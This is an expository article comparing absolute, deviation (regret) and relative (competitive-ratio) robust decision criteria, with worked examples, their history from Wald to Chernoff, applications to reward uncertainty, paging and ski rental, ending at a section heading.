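# Absolute, Deviation and Relative Robustness: How the Benchmark Shapes a Worst-Case Decision

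## Three ways to score a worst case

Robust decision criteria are rules for choosing among options when the result depends on facts the decision maker does not know and cannot assign probabilities to. They belong to decision theory, statistics and operations research, the mathematical study of planning and management. Kouvelis and Yu, in *Approaches for Handling Uncertainty in Decision Making*, list typical unknowns: labour costs, the availability of raw materials, future cash flows, competitors' responses to a new product, and demand in a region where a firm may build. An artificial agent faces the same difficulty when it has to act without knowing exactly what its designers want.

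A robust criterion recommends the option whose worst case is best. Three scores are commonly used to define "worst". One can score an option by its payoff, by how far that payoff falls short of the best payoff possible in the same circumstances, or by the fraction of that best payoff it secures. The three scores can lead to three different choices, even when the options and payoffs are the same.

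### Scenarios, options and the scenario optimum

A scenario is a possible state of the world. The menu is the set of options available to the decision maker, who picks an option x before learning which scenario s is true and then receives the payoff f(x, s). In *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization*, Goerigk and Schöbel (2015) call the set of scenarios likely enough to be worth considering the "uncertainty set". Someone has to choose which scenarios to include, but no scenario in the set is treated as more probable than another. For simplicity, we assume that every option is available in every scenario.

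The scenario optimum, z*(s), is the best payoff that any available option could achieve if s were known to be true:

z*(s) = the maximum of f(x, s) over all options x on the menu.

The value z*(s) is the best result achievable in scenario s with hindsight. Different scenarios usually have different best options, so no single option reaches z*(s) in all of them. If one did, each of the criteria below would accept it. The gap z*(s) − f(x, s) is option x's shortfall in scenario s, which most of the literature calls regret.

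The table below gives each criterion for payoffs and for costs. In the cost column, c(x, s) is the cost of option x in scenario s, and c*(s) is the lowest possible cost in that scenario.

| Criterion | Payoffs | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | maximize the minimum over s of f(x, s) | minimize the maximum over s of c(x, s) |
| Deviation | minimize the maximum over s of z*(s) − f(x, s) | minimize the maximum over s of c(x, s) − c*(s) |
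| Relative | maximize the minimum over s of f(x, s) / z*(s) | minimize the maximum over s of c(x, s) / c*(s) |

The relative criterion makes sense only if the optimum z* is positive in every scenario. Hauser, Krishnamurthy and Tütüncü (2013) state this condition in *Relative Robust Portfolio Optimization* and write the criterion as minimizing the largest value of (z* − f) / z*. That fraction equals 1 − f / z*, so this ranks options the same way as maximizing the smallest value of f / z*.

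Hauser and colleagues credit the names to Kouvelis and Yu, but Goerigk and Schöbel complain that the same concepts go by many names. One name they list for the absolute criterion is "absolute deviation", which is easily confused with the deviation criterion. The absolute criterion is also called maximin, the deviation criterion is called minimax regret or absolute regret, and the relative criterion is called relative regret or the competitive ratio.

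To show why one might compare a payoff with a hindsight figure, Hauser and colleagues give the example of an investment manager whose employer judges and pays her by her results relative to the competition. A bad year in which everyone loses money does her little harm, but she may lose her job if she earns less than everyone else in a good year, a risk that her payoff alone does not show. *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes, 2024) explains that, for a seller, the absolute criterion protects against low-revenue environments, while the two criteria that use the scenario optimum also guard against missing the upside in favorable ones.

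### One menu, three choices

This example has two scenarios, Low and High, and three options. P yields 10 in Low and 30 in High, Q yields 2 and 100, and R yields 6 and 60. The decision maker must choose one option without randomizing. The best payoff in Low is z*(Low) = 10, from P, and the best in High is z*(High) = 100, from Q.

| Step | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff in Low | 10 | 2 | 6 | |
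| Payoff in High | 30 | 100 | 60 | |
| **Worst payoff** | **10** | 2 | 6 | P |
| Shortfall in Low | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 6 = 4 | |
| Shortfall in High | 100 − 30 = 70 | 100 − 100 = 0 | 100 − 60 = 40 | |
| **Worst shortfall** | 70 | **8** | 40 | Q |
| Ratio in Low | 10 / 10 = 1 | 2 / 10 = 0.2 | 6 / 10 = 0.6 | |
| Ratio in High | 30 / 100 = 0.3 | 100 / 100 = 1 | 60 / 100 = 0.6 | |
| **Worst ratio** | 0.3 | 0.2 | **0.6** | R |

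The absolute criterion selects P, the deviation criterion selects Q, and the relative criterion selects R. Q comes last under the other two criteria. The decision maker has the same information in every block of the table.

If the decision maker were allowed to randomize, no criterion would select R. Suppose the decision maker could choose P with probability 8/15 and Q with probability 7/15, and judged the mixture by its average payoff in each scenario. The averages are about 6.27 in Low and 62.7 in High, better than R in both, and the worst ratio rises from 0.6 to about 0.63. The three criteria would still disagree. The absolute criterion still selects P for certain, the deviation criterion selects a mixture with roughly a tenth of the weight on P and the rest on Q, and the relative criterion selects the mixture of 8/15 P and 7/15 Q.

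The three criteria sometimes choose the same option. *Robust optimization criteria* (Coco, Solano-Charris and colleagues, 2014) works through a small routing problem with six paths from t to d, whose costs vary across three scenarios. The cheapest path costs 6, 7 and 6 in the three scenarios. The paper reports the worst cost and the worst excess, and the ratios in the last column are calculated by dividing the same costs.

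| Path | Costs | Worst cost | Worst excess over the cheapest | Worst ratio to the cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-0-3-d | 10, 10, 7 | **10** | **4** | **1.67** |
| t-0-2-3-d | 13, 7, 7 | 13 | 7 | 2.17 |
| t-0-2-4-d | 11, 8, 9 | 11 | 5 | 1.83 |
| t-1-4-d | 6, 12, 10 | 12 | 5 | 1.71 |
| t-1-2-3-d | 10, 12, 6 | 12 | 5 | 1.71 |
| t-1-2-4-d | 8, 13, 8 | 13 | 6 | 1.86 |

One path wins on all three criteria because the optimum is almost the same in every scenario. If it were exactly the same, the criteria would always agree, since subtracting a constant from every score, or dividing every score by a positive constant, doesn't change the ranking of worst cases. In the example of P, Q and R, the optimum in High is ten times the optimum in Low, so the criteria can easily disagree.

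### The benchmark as a number to subtract

The absolute and deviation criteria are two cases of one formula. Let b(s) be a benchmark, a score with which every option is compared in scenario s before the worst case is taken. Then

choose x to maximize the minimum over s of f(x, s) − b(s).

This is the absolute criterion when b(s) = 0 and the deviation criterion when b(s) = z*(s), since maximizing the smallest value of f − z* is the same as minimizing the largest shortfall. The baseline criterion sets b(s) to the payoff that a fixed reference policy earns in scenario s. The reference may be a demonstrator's recorded behaviour or a policy already in use, and the best option is the one whose smallest margin over it is largest.

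Suppose the reference earns 4 in Low and 45 in High. Each cell below gives an option's margins over the benchmark in Low and High, in that order, then the smaller margin and the scenario where it occurs.

| Benchmark (Low, High) | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (0, 0) | 10, 30: worst 10 in Low | 2, 100: worst 2 in Low | 6, 60: worst 6 in Low | P |
| Scenario optimum (10, 100) | 0, −70: worst −70 in High | −8, 0: worst −8 in Low | −4, −40: worst −40 in High | Q |
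| Reference policy (4, 45) | 6, −15: worst −15 in High | −2, 55: worst −2 in Low | 2, 15: worst 2 in Low | R |

An option's binding scenario is the one in which its margin is smallest, and only that scenario counts towards its score. With a benchmark of zero, Low binds for all three options because every option's payoff in Low is small. The payoffs in High then have no influence, so the absolute criterion would still select P even if Q's payoff there rose from 100 to a million. Subtracting the scenario optimum removes the part of a bad result that no option could have avoided. The remaining shortfall is at most 8 in Low but as much as 70 in High, so High becomes the binding scenario for P and R, and Q wins.

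The choice depends on the benchmark only through the difference d = b(High) − b(Low), since adding the same number to b in both scenarios lowers every margin equally. High is the worst case for P once d exceeds 20, for R once d exceeds 54, and for Q once d exceeds 98. P is the choice when d is below 24, R when d is between 24 and 58, and Q when d is above 58. The zero benchmark has d = 0, the reference policy d = 41 and the scenario optimum d = 90. A decision maker who could pick the reference freely could therefore obtain any of the three options without changing any payoff on the menu.

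The relative criterion divides where the others subtract, but it can still be expressed with the same formula. Lan (2021), in *Mitigate Overconservatism for Robust Optimization by Adapting to Opportunities*, studies benchmarks of the form b(s) = β z*(s), a fixed multiple of the scenario optimum. Anunrojwong and colleagues use the same expression and call the result λ-regret. A multiple of 0 gives the absolute criterion and a multiple of 1 gives the deviation criterion. The relative criterion lies somewhere in between, because an option secures at least the fraction β of the optimum in every scenario exactly when f(x, s) − β z*(s) is never negative. The best guaranteed ratio can therefore be found by raising β until no option meets this condition.

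At β = 0.5, the benchmark in the example is (5, 50). R exceeds it by 1 in Low and 10 in High, so a ratio above one half is possible. At β = 0.7, the benchmark is (7, 70) and every option falls below it in at least one scenario. Q has the smallest worst shortfall, 5. At β = 0.6, the benchmark is (6, 60), which R meets exactly in both scenarios, while P and Q each fall below it in one. This β equals R's worst ratio in the earlier table. Lan proves more generally that if the scenario optimum is always positive, exactly one multiple makes the best attainable worst margin zero. That multiple is the competitive ratio, and maximizing the worst margin at that multiple gives the same optimal policies as the relative criterion. The proof covers decisions taken in several stages, and Lan credits Averbakh with a similar result for a single stage.

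This benchmark, 0.6 z*(s), comes out of the comparison of options, whereas zero, the scenario optimum and the reference payoff can all be written down beforehand. Lan also treats the multiple as a way to set the level of caution, with larger values giving bolder choices. This holds in the example, where the choice changes from P to R at about 0.27 and from R to Q at about 0.64 as β rises from 0.

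### Reward functions as scenarios

So far, each option has been a single act and each scenario a fact about the outside world, but both ideas can be broader. A Markov decision process is a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step, the process is in some state and the agent takes one of the available actions. The state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't affect those probabilities. A reward function assigns each state-action pair a number measuring how desirable that step is. A policy is a rule that determines the agent's action in each situation.

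An agent that follows a policy collects a series of rewards. Their total is the return, and many models give later rewards less weight. Because of chance, the same policy can produce different returns on different runs, and the average over those runs is the policy's expected return. If the reward function is known, the agent's problem is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

Now suppose the reward function is in doubt. The agent knows how its actions change the world but not which of several reward functions says what is worth doing. Each candidate it cannot rule out is a reward hypothesis. The translation into the earlier terms is direct:

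- the menu is the set of policies,
- a scenario is a reward hypothesis,
- the payoff f(x, s) is the expected return of policy x under hypothesis s,
- the scenario optimum z*(s) is the highest expected return that any policy could earn if s were the true reward function.

The criterion takes the worst case over the reward hypotheses because they have no probabilities, while the expected return averages over the chance events inside the process, which do. Anunrojwong and colleagues separate the two kinds of uncertainty in the same way in their seller's problem, where a scenario is an entire distribution of what buyers are willing to pay and the payoff is the expected revenue under that distribution.

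For example, an agent might have a limited number of steps to move around a grid of red and blue tokens. Under the first hypothesis, a red token is worth 1 and a blue token is worth 0. Under the second, a blue token is worth 10 and a red token is worth 0. Policy P collects 10 red and 3 blue tokens, Q collects 2 red and 10 blue, and R collects 6 of each. Their returns under the two hypotheses are (10, 30), (2, 100) and (6, 60), the same numbers as before, with the first hypothesis corresponding to Low and the second to High.

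In Lan's multi-stage problems, a policy likewise replaces the single act in the formula. The decision maker learns the scenario gradually, as when a trader sees a new price each day. With reward hypotheses, the decision maker may never learn which one is true. Hauser and colleagues describe a comparable situation in finance, where investors cannot observe the true expected returns of their assets even after the investment period ends. In such cases nobody ever measures the actual shortfall. The decision maker can only calculate beforehand how large it would be under each hypothesis.

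The closest problem to this set-up in operations research is that of unknown weights. Weber (2025), in *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions*, considers a decision maker who cares about several criteria, such as the profit and the carbon footprint of a portfolio, but cannot say how much weight each deserves. Each set of weights gives a different objective, so there are infinitely many scenarios. Weber applies the relative criterion and shows that it is enough to check the cases where one criterion has all the weight. If an option achieves at least a fraction ρ of the maximum on each criterion alone, then its weighted total is at least ρ times the weighted total of those maxima. No option can exceed the weighted total of the maxima, so the option achieves at least ρ of the true optimum whatever the weights. In the token example, R therefore earns at least 0.6 of the optimum under any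 mixture of the two hypotheses, as well as under either one alone. With equal weights, R earns 33 and the best policy, Q, earns 51, a ratio of about 0.65.

Under both the absolute and deviation criteria, a policy's worst case over all mixtures of hypotheses can be found by checking only the pure hypotheses. Expected return is linear in the reward function, so the lowest return occurs at a pure hypothesis. This linearity also makes the optimal return z* a convex function of the mixture weights, so the largest shortfall occurs at a pure hypothesis too. Hauser and colleagues base their treatment of scenario sets with finitely many corners on this convexity.

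With reward hypotheses, finding each scenario optimum z*(s) means solving a complete planning problem. Hauser and colleagues count three levels of optimization in the criteria that use z*(s) and two in the absolute criterion. The extra work is modest for a short list of scenarios because, as Goerigk and Schöbel point out, one can compute each z*(s) first and then treat it as a constant. Bertsimas and Dunning (2020) argue in *Relative Robust and Adaptive Optimization* that the added computation is not significant for many problems of interest, although the field had preferred absolute objectives for about ten years, partly because they seemed easier to solve.

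Reward functions raise a harder problem because their units are arbitrary. Suppose the designers had written the second hypothesis with a blue token worth 1 instead of 10. Only blue tokens would still matter under it, and Q would still be the best policy. The returns become (10, 3) for P, (2, 10) for Q and (6, 6) for R. R now has the best worst payoff, 6, and the smallest worst shortfall, 4, so the change of units alone has changed which policy two of the three criteria select. The relative criterion selects R either way, since the factor of ten cancels between f and z*. Weber gives this as a main reason for preferring ratios when the criteria come in different units.

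The drawback of ratios is that they depend on where zero lies. If the agent earned a flat fee of 20 for taking part, every policy's return would rise by 20 under both hypotheses. The absolute criterion would still select P and the deviation criterion would still select Q. The relative criterion would switch from R to Q, whose worst ratio would be 22/30, or 0.73, against 80/120, or 0.67, for R. Weber correctly notes that adding a suitable constant to each criterion can always make the optimum positive without changing the best option for each set of weights, but the robust choice can still change, as it does here. The deviation criterion is the least sensitive of the three to constants. A fee paid under only one hypothesis would raise f and z* by the same amount under that hypothesis and leave every shortfall unchanged, while the same fee could change the choice under the absolute criterion.

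## From worst payoff to worst regret, 1945 to 1954

### Wald's rule and the game against nature

The mathematician Abraham Wald brought the absolute criterion into statistics. He wanted a single theory for every problem of drawing conclusions from data. In his general problem, a statistician observes a random process and knows only that its probability distribution belongs to a given class. The statistician needs a rule for deciding how much data to collect and what to conclude from it. Each distribution in the class is a scenario, each rule is an option, and a rule's average loss under a distribution is its cost in that scenario. In 1945 Wald proposed choosing the rule whose largest average loss is smallest. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) obtained the main results of an earlier paper from weaker assumptions, and he published a book with the same title in 1950.

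*The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* describes Wald's rule as an adaptation of John von Neumann's work on two-person zero-sum games, with uncertainty, called Nature, as the opponent. In such a game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a player who wants a guarantee should assume that the opponent will find the most damaging reply. In the example of P, Q and R, Nature would answer any choice with Low, so the decision maker could do no better than choose P, with its payoff of 10.

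In *Games and Decisions*, Luce and Raiffa (1957) explain where the comparison fails. In a zero-sum game, each player's cautious strategy is a best reply to the other's, so each has a reason to expect caution from the other. But nature gains nothing from the decision maker's losses and has no reason to pick Low. They add that the rule may still be wise where extreme caution makes sense.

They also show that this caution can mean giving up a large possible payoff for a tiny guaranteed one. Suppose option A pays 0 in one scenario and 100 in the other, while option B pays 1 in both. The absolute criterion selects B, and would still select it if B paid only 0.00001.

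The absolute criterion can also rank quite different options as equal. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, describe a firm that must set a price of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 without knowing its rival's price. Each unit costs 1 to make. A single customer will pay up to 4 and buys from the cheaper firm, and equal prices give each firm half the sale on average. Every price from 1 to 4 has a worst profit of 0, so the absolute criterion treats them as equal, although a price of 1 can never earn a profit. Discarding each price that another price matches or beats in every scenario still leaves 2 and 3 tied. The deviation criterion selects 3 because its profit is never more than 0.5 below the best possible against the rival's price, while the profit from a price of 2 can fall short by 1.

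### Savage's subtraction

Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's book in 1951 and objected that the worst-case rule is too pessimistic when applied to payoffs. He proposed applying it instead to shortfalls, the difference between each payoff and the best payoff possible in the same scenario. The largest shortfall is 1 for A and 99 for B, so A is the better choice under his rule. Luce and Raiffa still call both rules ultraconservative, because under each, an option's worst scenario alone determines its ranking.

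The two rules coincide in many of Wald's problems. Statisticians usually count the loss from a correct conclusion as zero. For any given distribution, some procedure reaches the correct conclusion without collecting data, so the lowest possible loss is zero in every scenario and any loss is already a shortfall from the best possible result. Savage wanted to keep such losses distinct from negative payoffs, and *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), first published in 1954, has a section on the confusion between the two.

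Luce and Raiffa give an argument for the subtraction. Suppose the decision maker receives a bonus if a particular scenario occurs, whatever option he has chosen. The bonus gives him no reason to choose differently. Yet a bonus of 60 in Low would change the payoffs to (70, 30) for P, (62, 100) for Q and (66, 60) for R, and the absolute criterion would switch from P to Q. The deviation criterion would still select Q because every shortfall stays the same, as it does with a fee paid under only one reward hypothesis.

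This argument counts against the absolute criterion, but it doesn't show that the scenario optimum is the right thing to subtract. Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, study a rule that instead subtracts the lowest payoff on the menu in each scenario. This also cancels any bonus, but two rules that cancel bonuses can still select different options. In the example, the smallest margins under this rule are 0 for P, 0 for Q and 4 for R, so it selects R.

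Savage proposed the regret rule but eventually rejected the minimax approach behind it. Luce and Raiffa present the rule as his suggested improvement on Wald's, so in 1951 he was doing more than describing it. His 1954 book starts from a different theory, in which a person assigns probabilities to the scenarios and maximizes expected utility. In later chapters he tries to justify the minimax rules within that theory, and one chapter collects objections to them. In a preface dated June 1971, Savage admits that he had promised such justifications for the standard statistical methods and had not found them, and he lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" ones.

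### What Milnor's axioms separate

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, studied the rival criteria through axioms, general conditions that a reasonable criterion might have to satisfy. The paper was published in 1954. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), the economist Leonid Hurwicz had already characterized a criterion of his own with axioms from a discussion paper by the statistician Herman Chernoff.

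The table follows Puppe and Schlag's account of Milnor's conditions.

| Axiom | Requirement | Absolute | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The criterion ranks all the options on a menu without cycles | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | The labels of options and scenarios do not matter | Yes | Yes |
| Domination | An option that pays more in every scenario ranks higher | Yes | Yes |
| Continuity | Small changes in payoffs do not cause a ranking to jump | Yes | Yes |
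| Column duplication | Listing the same scenario twice changes nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Convexity | If two options tie, a coin toss between them is at least as good as either | Yes | Yes |
| Row adjunction | Adding an option never changes the ranking of the others | Yes | **No** |
| Special row adjunction | Adding an option that is not the sole best in any scenario never changes the ranking of the others | Yes | Yes |
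| Column linearity | Adding a constant to every payoff in one scenario changes nothing | **No** | Yes |

Milnor proved that the absolute criterion is the only one that satisfies the first six axioms and row adjunction, and that the deviation criterion is the only one that satisfies the first six, special row adjunction and column linearity. Both also satisfy a condition in TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) that multiplying every payoff in the table by the same positive number changes nothing. That condition does not cover rescaling a single scenario, and axioms for the competitive ratio came much later.

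Luce and Raiffa report a theorem of Chernoff's that severely limits which criteria can keep both row adjunction and column linearity. If a criterion ignores irrelevant options, satisfies a condition that implies column linearity, meets several milder requirements and ignores the labels of the scenarios, it must rank options by their average payoff, as though every scenario were equally likely. In the example, the averages are 20 for P, 51 for Q and 33 for R.

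However, averaging violates column duplication. Dividing Low into nine scenarios with identical payoffs would give averages of 12 for P, 11.8 for Q and 11.4 for R, so averaging would choose P. Luce and Raiffa mention an organism that may stay still or move. One observer might list "moves" as a single scenario, while another might list "moves left" and "moves right" separately. A decision maker who has no probabilities and does not want the choice to depend on how scenarios are listed has to give up either row adjunction or column linearity.

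### How an unchosen option changes the choice

Giving up row adjunction led to the main objection to regret. Luce and Raiffa quote Chernoff's 1954 statement that the deviation criterion may select one of four options, then switch to another when a rejected option becomes unavailable. Chernoff thought a reasonable criterion should not let an undesirable option influence the choice among the rest.

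The effect appears when T, which pays 50 in Low and 0 in High, is added to P, Q and R. The scenario optimum rises from 10 to 50 in Low and stays at 100 in High. Each pair of numbers below lists the value for Low first, then High.

| Option | Payoffs | Worst payoff | Shortfalls | Worst shortfall | Ratios | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10, 30 | **10** | 40, 70 | 70 | 0.2, 0.3 | **0.2** |
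| Q | 2, 100 | 2 | 48, 0 | 48 | 0.04, 1 | 0.04 |
| R | 6, 60 | 6 | 44, 40 | **44** | 0.12, 0.6 | 0.12 |
| T | 50, 0 | 0 | 0, 100 | 100 | 1, 0 | 0 |

All three criteria rank T last, yet adding it changes the deviation criterion's choice from Q to R and the relative criterion's from R to P. The absolute criterion still chooses P. T increases every other option's shortfall by 40 in Low and by nothing in High. Q's worst shortfall was already in Low, so it rises by the full 40, from 8 to 48. R's worst shortfall was 40 in High, and it rises only to 44, now in Low. Under the relative criterion, T divides every other option's ratio in Low by five. P still has the highest ratio in Low among these options because its ratio there was 1.

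The earlier thresholds for subtracted benchmarks give the same result, because T reduces the difference between the benchmarks in High and Low from 90 to 50, which is in the range where R is chosen.

A benchmark that does not depend on the menu cannot have this effect. If b(s) is zero, or the payoff of a fixed reference policy, an option's smallest margin does not depend on which other options are available. A new option may be chosen, but adding it cannot reorder the existing ones. Any benchmark computed from the menu, whether the best payoff, the worst, the average or the median, is open to Chernoff's objection, because a new option can shift it more in one scenario than in another. For example, subtracting the lowest payoff selects R before T is added and P afterwards.

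Takahara, Nakano and Kijima (1978), in *Characterization of the Satisfactory Decision Principle*, similarly distinguish between kinds of target. Their decision maker accepts every option that meets a target in each scenario. A constant target corresponds to the absolute criterion, and a target at a fixed distance below the scenario optimum corresponds to the deviation criterion. They also mention using the current alternative's performance as the target, which is a fixed benchmark as long as that alternative stays the same.

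The example assumes that the decision maker cannot randomize. Otherwise T would be useful, because choosing it with probability 0.66 and Q with probability 0.34 yields an average of about 34 in both scenarios. But randomizing does not remove the objection. If the new option paid (11, 0) instead, the best mixture under the deviation criterion would give it no weight, but adding it would still raise the weight on P from about 10.3% to 11.5%.

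Chernoff also complained that a tiny advantage in one scenario can outweigh a large advantage in another. R is better than Q by 4 in Low and worse by 40 in High, yet the regret criterion selects R when T is available. The absolute criterion has the same problem, since it ranks P above Q even though P is better by 8 in Low and worse by 70 in High. Chernoff's other complaint was that nobody had shown that differences in utility measure regret. Going from a utility of 5 to 3 may not feel the same as going from 11 to 9.

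### Replies to Chernoff

One defence of regret is that forgone options matter to the person choosing. Gulko and Leung give cases where people care mainly about relative performance, such as that of a hunter who can escape a bear by outrunning his companions. They also report an experiment in which 106 people chose between $6 and a good pen, and 36% took the pen. When the experimenters offered another 115 people the same choice with an unattractive pen added, 46% took the good pen and 2% took the unattractive one.

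The experiment shows that people's choices can depend on options they reject, but it does not support the deviation criterion. Adding an option that another beats in every scenario doesn't change the scenario optimum, so the deviation criterion could never produce this shift. Gulko and Leung take the shift as evidence for subtracting the lowest payoff instead. Chernoff was also asking how people should choose, which can't be settled by showing how they commonly do.

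The defence is stronger when a missed opportunity has real consequences, as it does for the investment manager who may lose her job if competitors do better. But then the payoff should include the harm from missing out, and one would need to show that this harm grows in proportion to the shortfall, which is Chernoff's complaint about measuring regret again. The manager's employer also compares her with what competitors actually earned, which may be well below the best result possible in hindsight, so T would damage her position only if a competitor had chosen it.

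A new option can also carry information. In Luce and Raiffa's example, a man in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon because he doubts the quality of the steak. When he learns that the kitchen also serves snails and frog's legs, he switches to steak. He detests both dishes but believes that only good restaurants serve them. His switch is sensible, but it does not support regret, because the new dishes changed his view of which scenario was true. Luce and Raiffa recommend redefining the scenarios so that the menu no longer provides such clues. T, however, changes the choice without providing any information about whether Low or High is true.

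Comparing options two at a time prevents a third option from affecting the regret between them, but with three scenarios this method can fail to select an option. With two scenarios it works, because the comparison always favours the option with the higher total payoff. Luce and Raiffa give a three-scenario example in which option A pays (10, 5, 1), B pays (0, 10, 4) and C pays (5, 2, 10). A beats B because its largest shortfall is 5, against 10 for B. Similarly, B beats C with 6 against 8, and C beats A with 5 against 9. Every option loses to another, so the method selects none of them.

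In 2011 the economist Jörg Stoye instead gave axioms for minimax regret that accept its dependence on the menu but limit it. Gulko and Leung set these axioms out. One requires that the ranking of two options stay the same when the decision maker mixes every option on the menu with the same further option. The absolute criterion violates this axiom. Another, essentially Milnor's special row adjunction, allows a new option to affect the ranking only if it is strictly the best in at least one scenario. Adding an option that pays (9, 50) therefore cannot change the choice among P, Q and R, but adding T may, because T is the best option in Low.

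Stoye's axioms show that the deviation criterion does not react to the menu arbitrarily, because they identify exactly which added options can affect the choice. They do not answer Chernoff's objection, since T is the best option in one scenario but still a poor choice overall. They also won't persuade anyone who doubts the restricted independence axiom. Gulko and Leung replace that axiom with its opposite, under which new options that are never strictly the worst do not affect the choice, and obtain the rule that subtracts the lowest payoff. They concede that which of the two axioms is more reasonable depends on the person and the problem. Luce and Raiffa side with Chernoff, though they call his independence condition somewhat controversial.

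Milnor's proofs also assume that the same payoffs are possible in every scenario. Puppe and Schlag found that if every possible payoff in one scenario lies below every possible payoff in another, symmetry cannot be applied to the two scenarios, and a decision maker can ignore either one without violating the axioms. If 2, 6 and 10 were the only payoffs possible in Low, and 30, 60 and 100 the only ones possible in High, Milnor's axioms for the absolute criterion would allow a rule that looked only at High and selected Q. Puppe and Schlag restored the uniqueness of both criteria by requiring the ranges of payoffs to overlap and by strengthening the axioms about mixtures.

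## The competitive ratio and the naming of the three criteria, 1985 to 2000

### Judging an algorithm with hindsight

Computer scientists made the relative criterion a standard tool under the name "competitive ratio". They use it for online algorithms, which have to respond to each request before seeing the next. In memory management, a typical case, a computer's fast memory holds k pages of data and a larger, slower memory holds the rest. When a program requests a page that is not in the fast memory, a page fault occurs, and the system has to fetch that page and discard another to make room. Each discarding rule is an option, each sequence of requests is a scenario, and the cost is the number of page faults.

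The absolute criterion cannot distinguish between deterministic rules, which use no randomness. If there are more than k pages, then for every such rule there is a sequence in which each request is for a page missing from the fast memory and so causes a fault. All the rules therefore have the same worst-case number of faults. Averages might distinguish them, but Brafman and Tennenholtz explain in *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria* that computer scientists turned to the competitive ratio because a suitable average case is hard to define.

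In 1985 Daniel Sleator and Robert Tarjan compared each rule with the best policy for a request sequence known entirely in advance. That policy discards the page whose next request is furthest away. If there are k + 1 pages, it faults at most once in every k requests, so no deterministic rule can guarantee fewer than k times the optimal number of faults. Sleator and Tarjan showed that discarding the least recently used page achieves this factor of k. Borodin and El-Yaniv's textbook *Online Computation and Competitive Analysis* (1998) shows that discarding the newest page achieves no fixed factor. When a program alternates between two pages, that rule can fault at every request, while the best policy faults only once.

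An algorithm is c-competitive if, for some constant b, its cost on every sequence is at most c times the optimum plus b. Its competitive ratio is the smallest such c. The optimum here is the scenario optimum, the lowest cost that any rule on the menu achieves on that sequence, and no single rule achieves it on every sequence. Anna Karlin and colleagues introduced the word "competitive" a few years after Sleator and Tarjan's paper, though Ronald Graham had made a similar comparison for scheduling in the 1960s.

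Ratios work better than differences for this problem. Even the best rule falls further behind the optimum as the sequence gets longer, so every rule's worst-case regret is infinite unless the length is fixed in advance. The competitive ratio stays at k however long the program runs.

### Ski rental

In the ski rental problem, a skier does not know how many days she will ski this season. Each morning she can rent skis for 1 or buy them for 10 and pay nothing more. El-Yaniv, Kaniel and Linial, in *Competitive optimal on-line leasing*, describe the same problem for someone who needs equipment, such as a computer, for an unknown number of periods.

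A scenario is a season of n days, with no upper limit on n. An option is the day k on which the skier buys if the season lasts that long. She pays n if the season ends before day k. Otherwise she pays k − 1 in rent and 10 for the skis, for a total of k + 9. With hindsight, she would rent throughout a season of up to ten days and buy on the first day of a longer one, so the lowest possible cost is the smaller of n and 10.

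| Buy on day | Worst cost | Worst regret | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **10** | **9** | 10 |
| 2 | 11 | **9** | 5.5 |
| 5 | 14 | **9** | 2.8 |
| 9 | 18 | **9** | 2 |
| 10 | 19 | **9** | **1.9** |
| 11 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 15 | 24 | 14 | 2.4 |
| Never | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Under the absolute criterion, the worst case is any season that lasts at least until day k. The cost is then k + 9, which is smallest when k = 1, so the skier buys at once and never pays more than 10.

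For the other two criteria, the worst case is a season that ends on the day she buys. A longer season would cost her no more, and the optimum would be at least as high. If k is 10 or less, the optimum in that season is k, so her regret is (k + 9) − k = 9. If k is more than 10, the optimum is 10 and her regret is k − 1, which is at least 10. Under the deviation criterion, days 1 to 10 are therefore equally good.

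For k up to 10, the ratio in the same season is (k + 9)/k, which falls from 10 on day 1 to 1.9 on day 10. From day 11 it is (k + 9)/10, which starts at 2 and keeps rising, so day 10 is the best choice under the relative criterion. In general, if the skis cost B times the daily rent and B is a whole number, the best ratio is 2 − 1/B.

Each day the skier waits to buy, up to day 10, adds 1 to both her cost in the worst season and the optimum for that season, so the difference stays the same while the ratio falls. If the benchmark is β times the optimum and she buys on day k, her worst excess over the benchmark is 9 + (1 − β)k. Day 1 is therefore best if β is below 1, and day 10 is best if β is above 1. The deviation criterion sets β to 1, the point where the choice changes. At β = 1.9 the worst excess for day 10 is zero, so 1.9 is again the competitive ratio. It exceeds 1 because costs lie above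 the optimum, whereas payoffs lie below it.

The ten tied options do badly in seasons of different lengths. Buying on day 1 wastes 9 if the skier skis once and nothing if she skis ten times. Buying on day 10 wastes nothing in a season of up to nine days and 9 in any longer one. A skier who uses the deviation criterion needs another reason to choose among them.

All these results assume that the season could last indefinitely. If she knew it could not exceed 15 days, renting throughout would have a worst regret of 15 − 10 = 5 and a worst ratio of 1.5, and she would choose it under both the deviation and the relative criterion. She would still buy at once under the absolute criterion.

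The tie also disappears if the skier can choose the purchase day at random and judges each set of probabilities by its average cost in each season. Under the deviation criterion, the skier then buys on day 1 with probability 39% and on days 2 to 10 with probabilities that rise from about 4% to 10%, which lowers the worst average regret to about 3.5. Under the relative criterion, the probability is only 6% on day 1 and rises each day to 15% on day 10, for a worst average ratio of about 1.54. Under the absolute criterion, the skier still buys on day 1 for certain.

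### Kouvelis and Yu's three names

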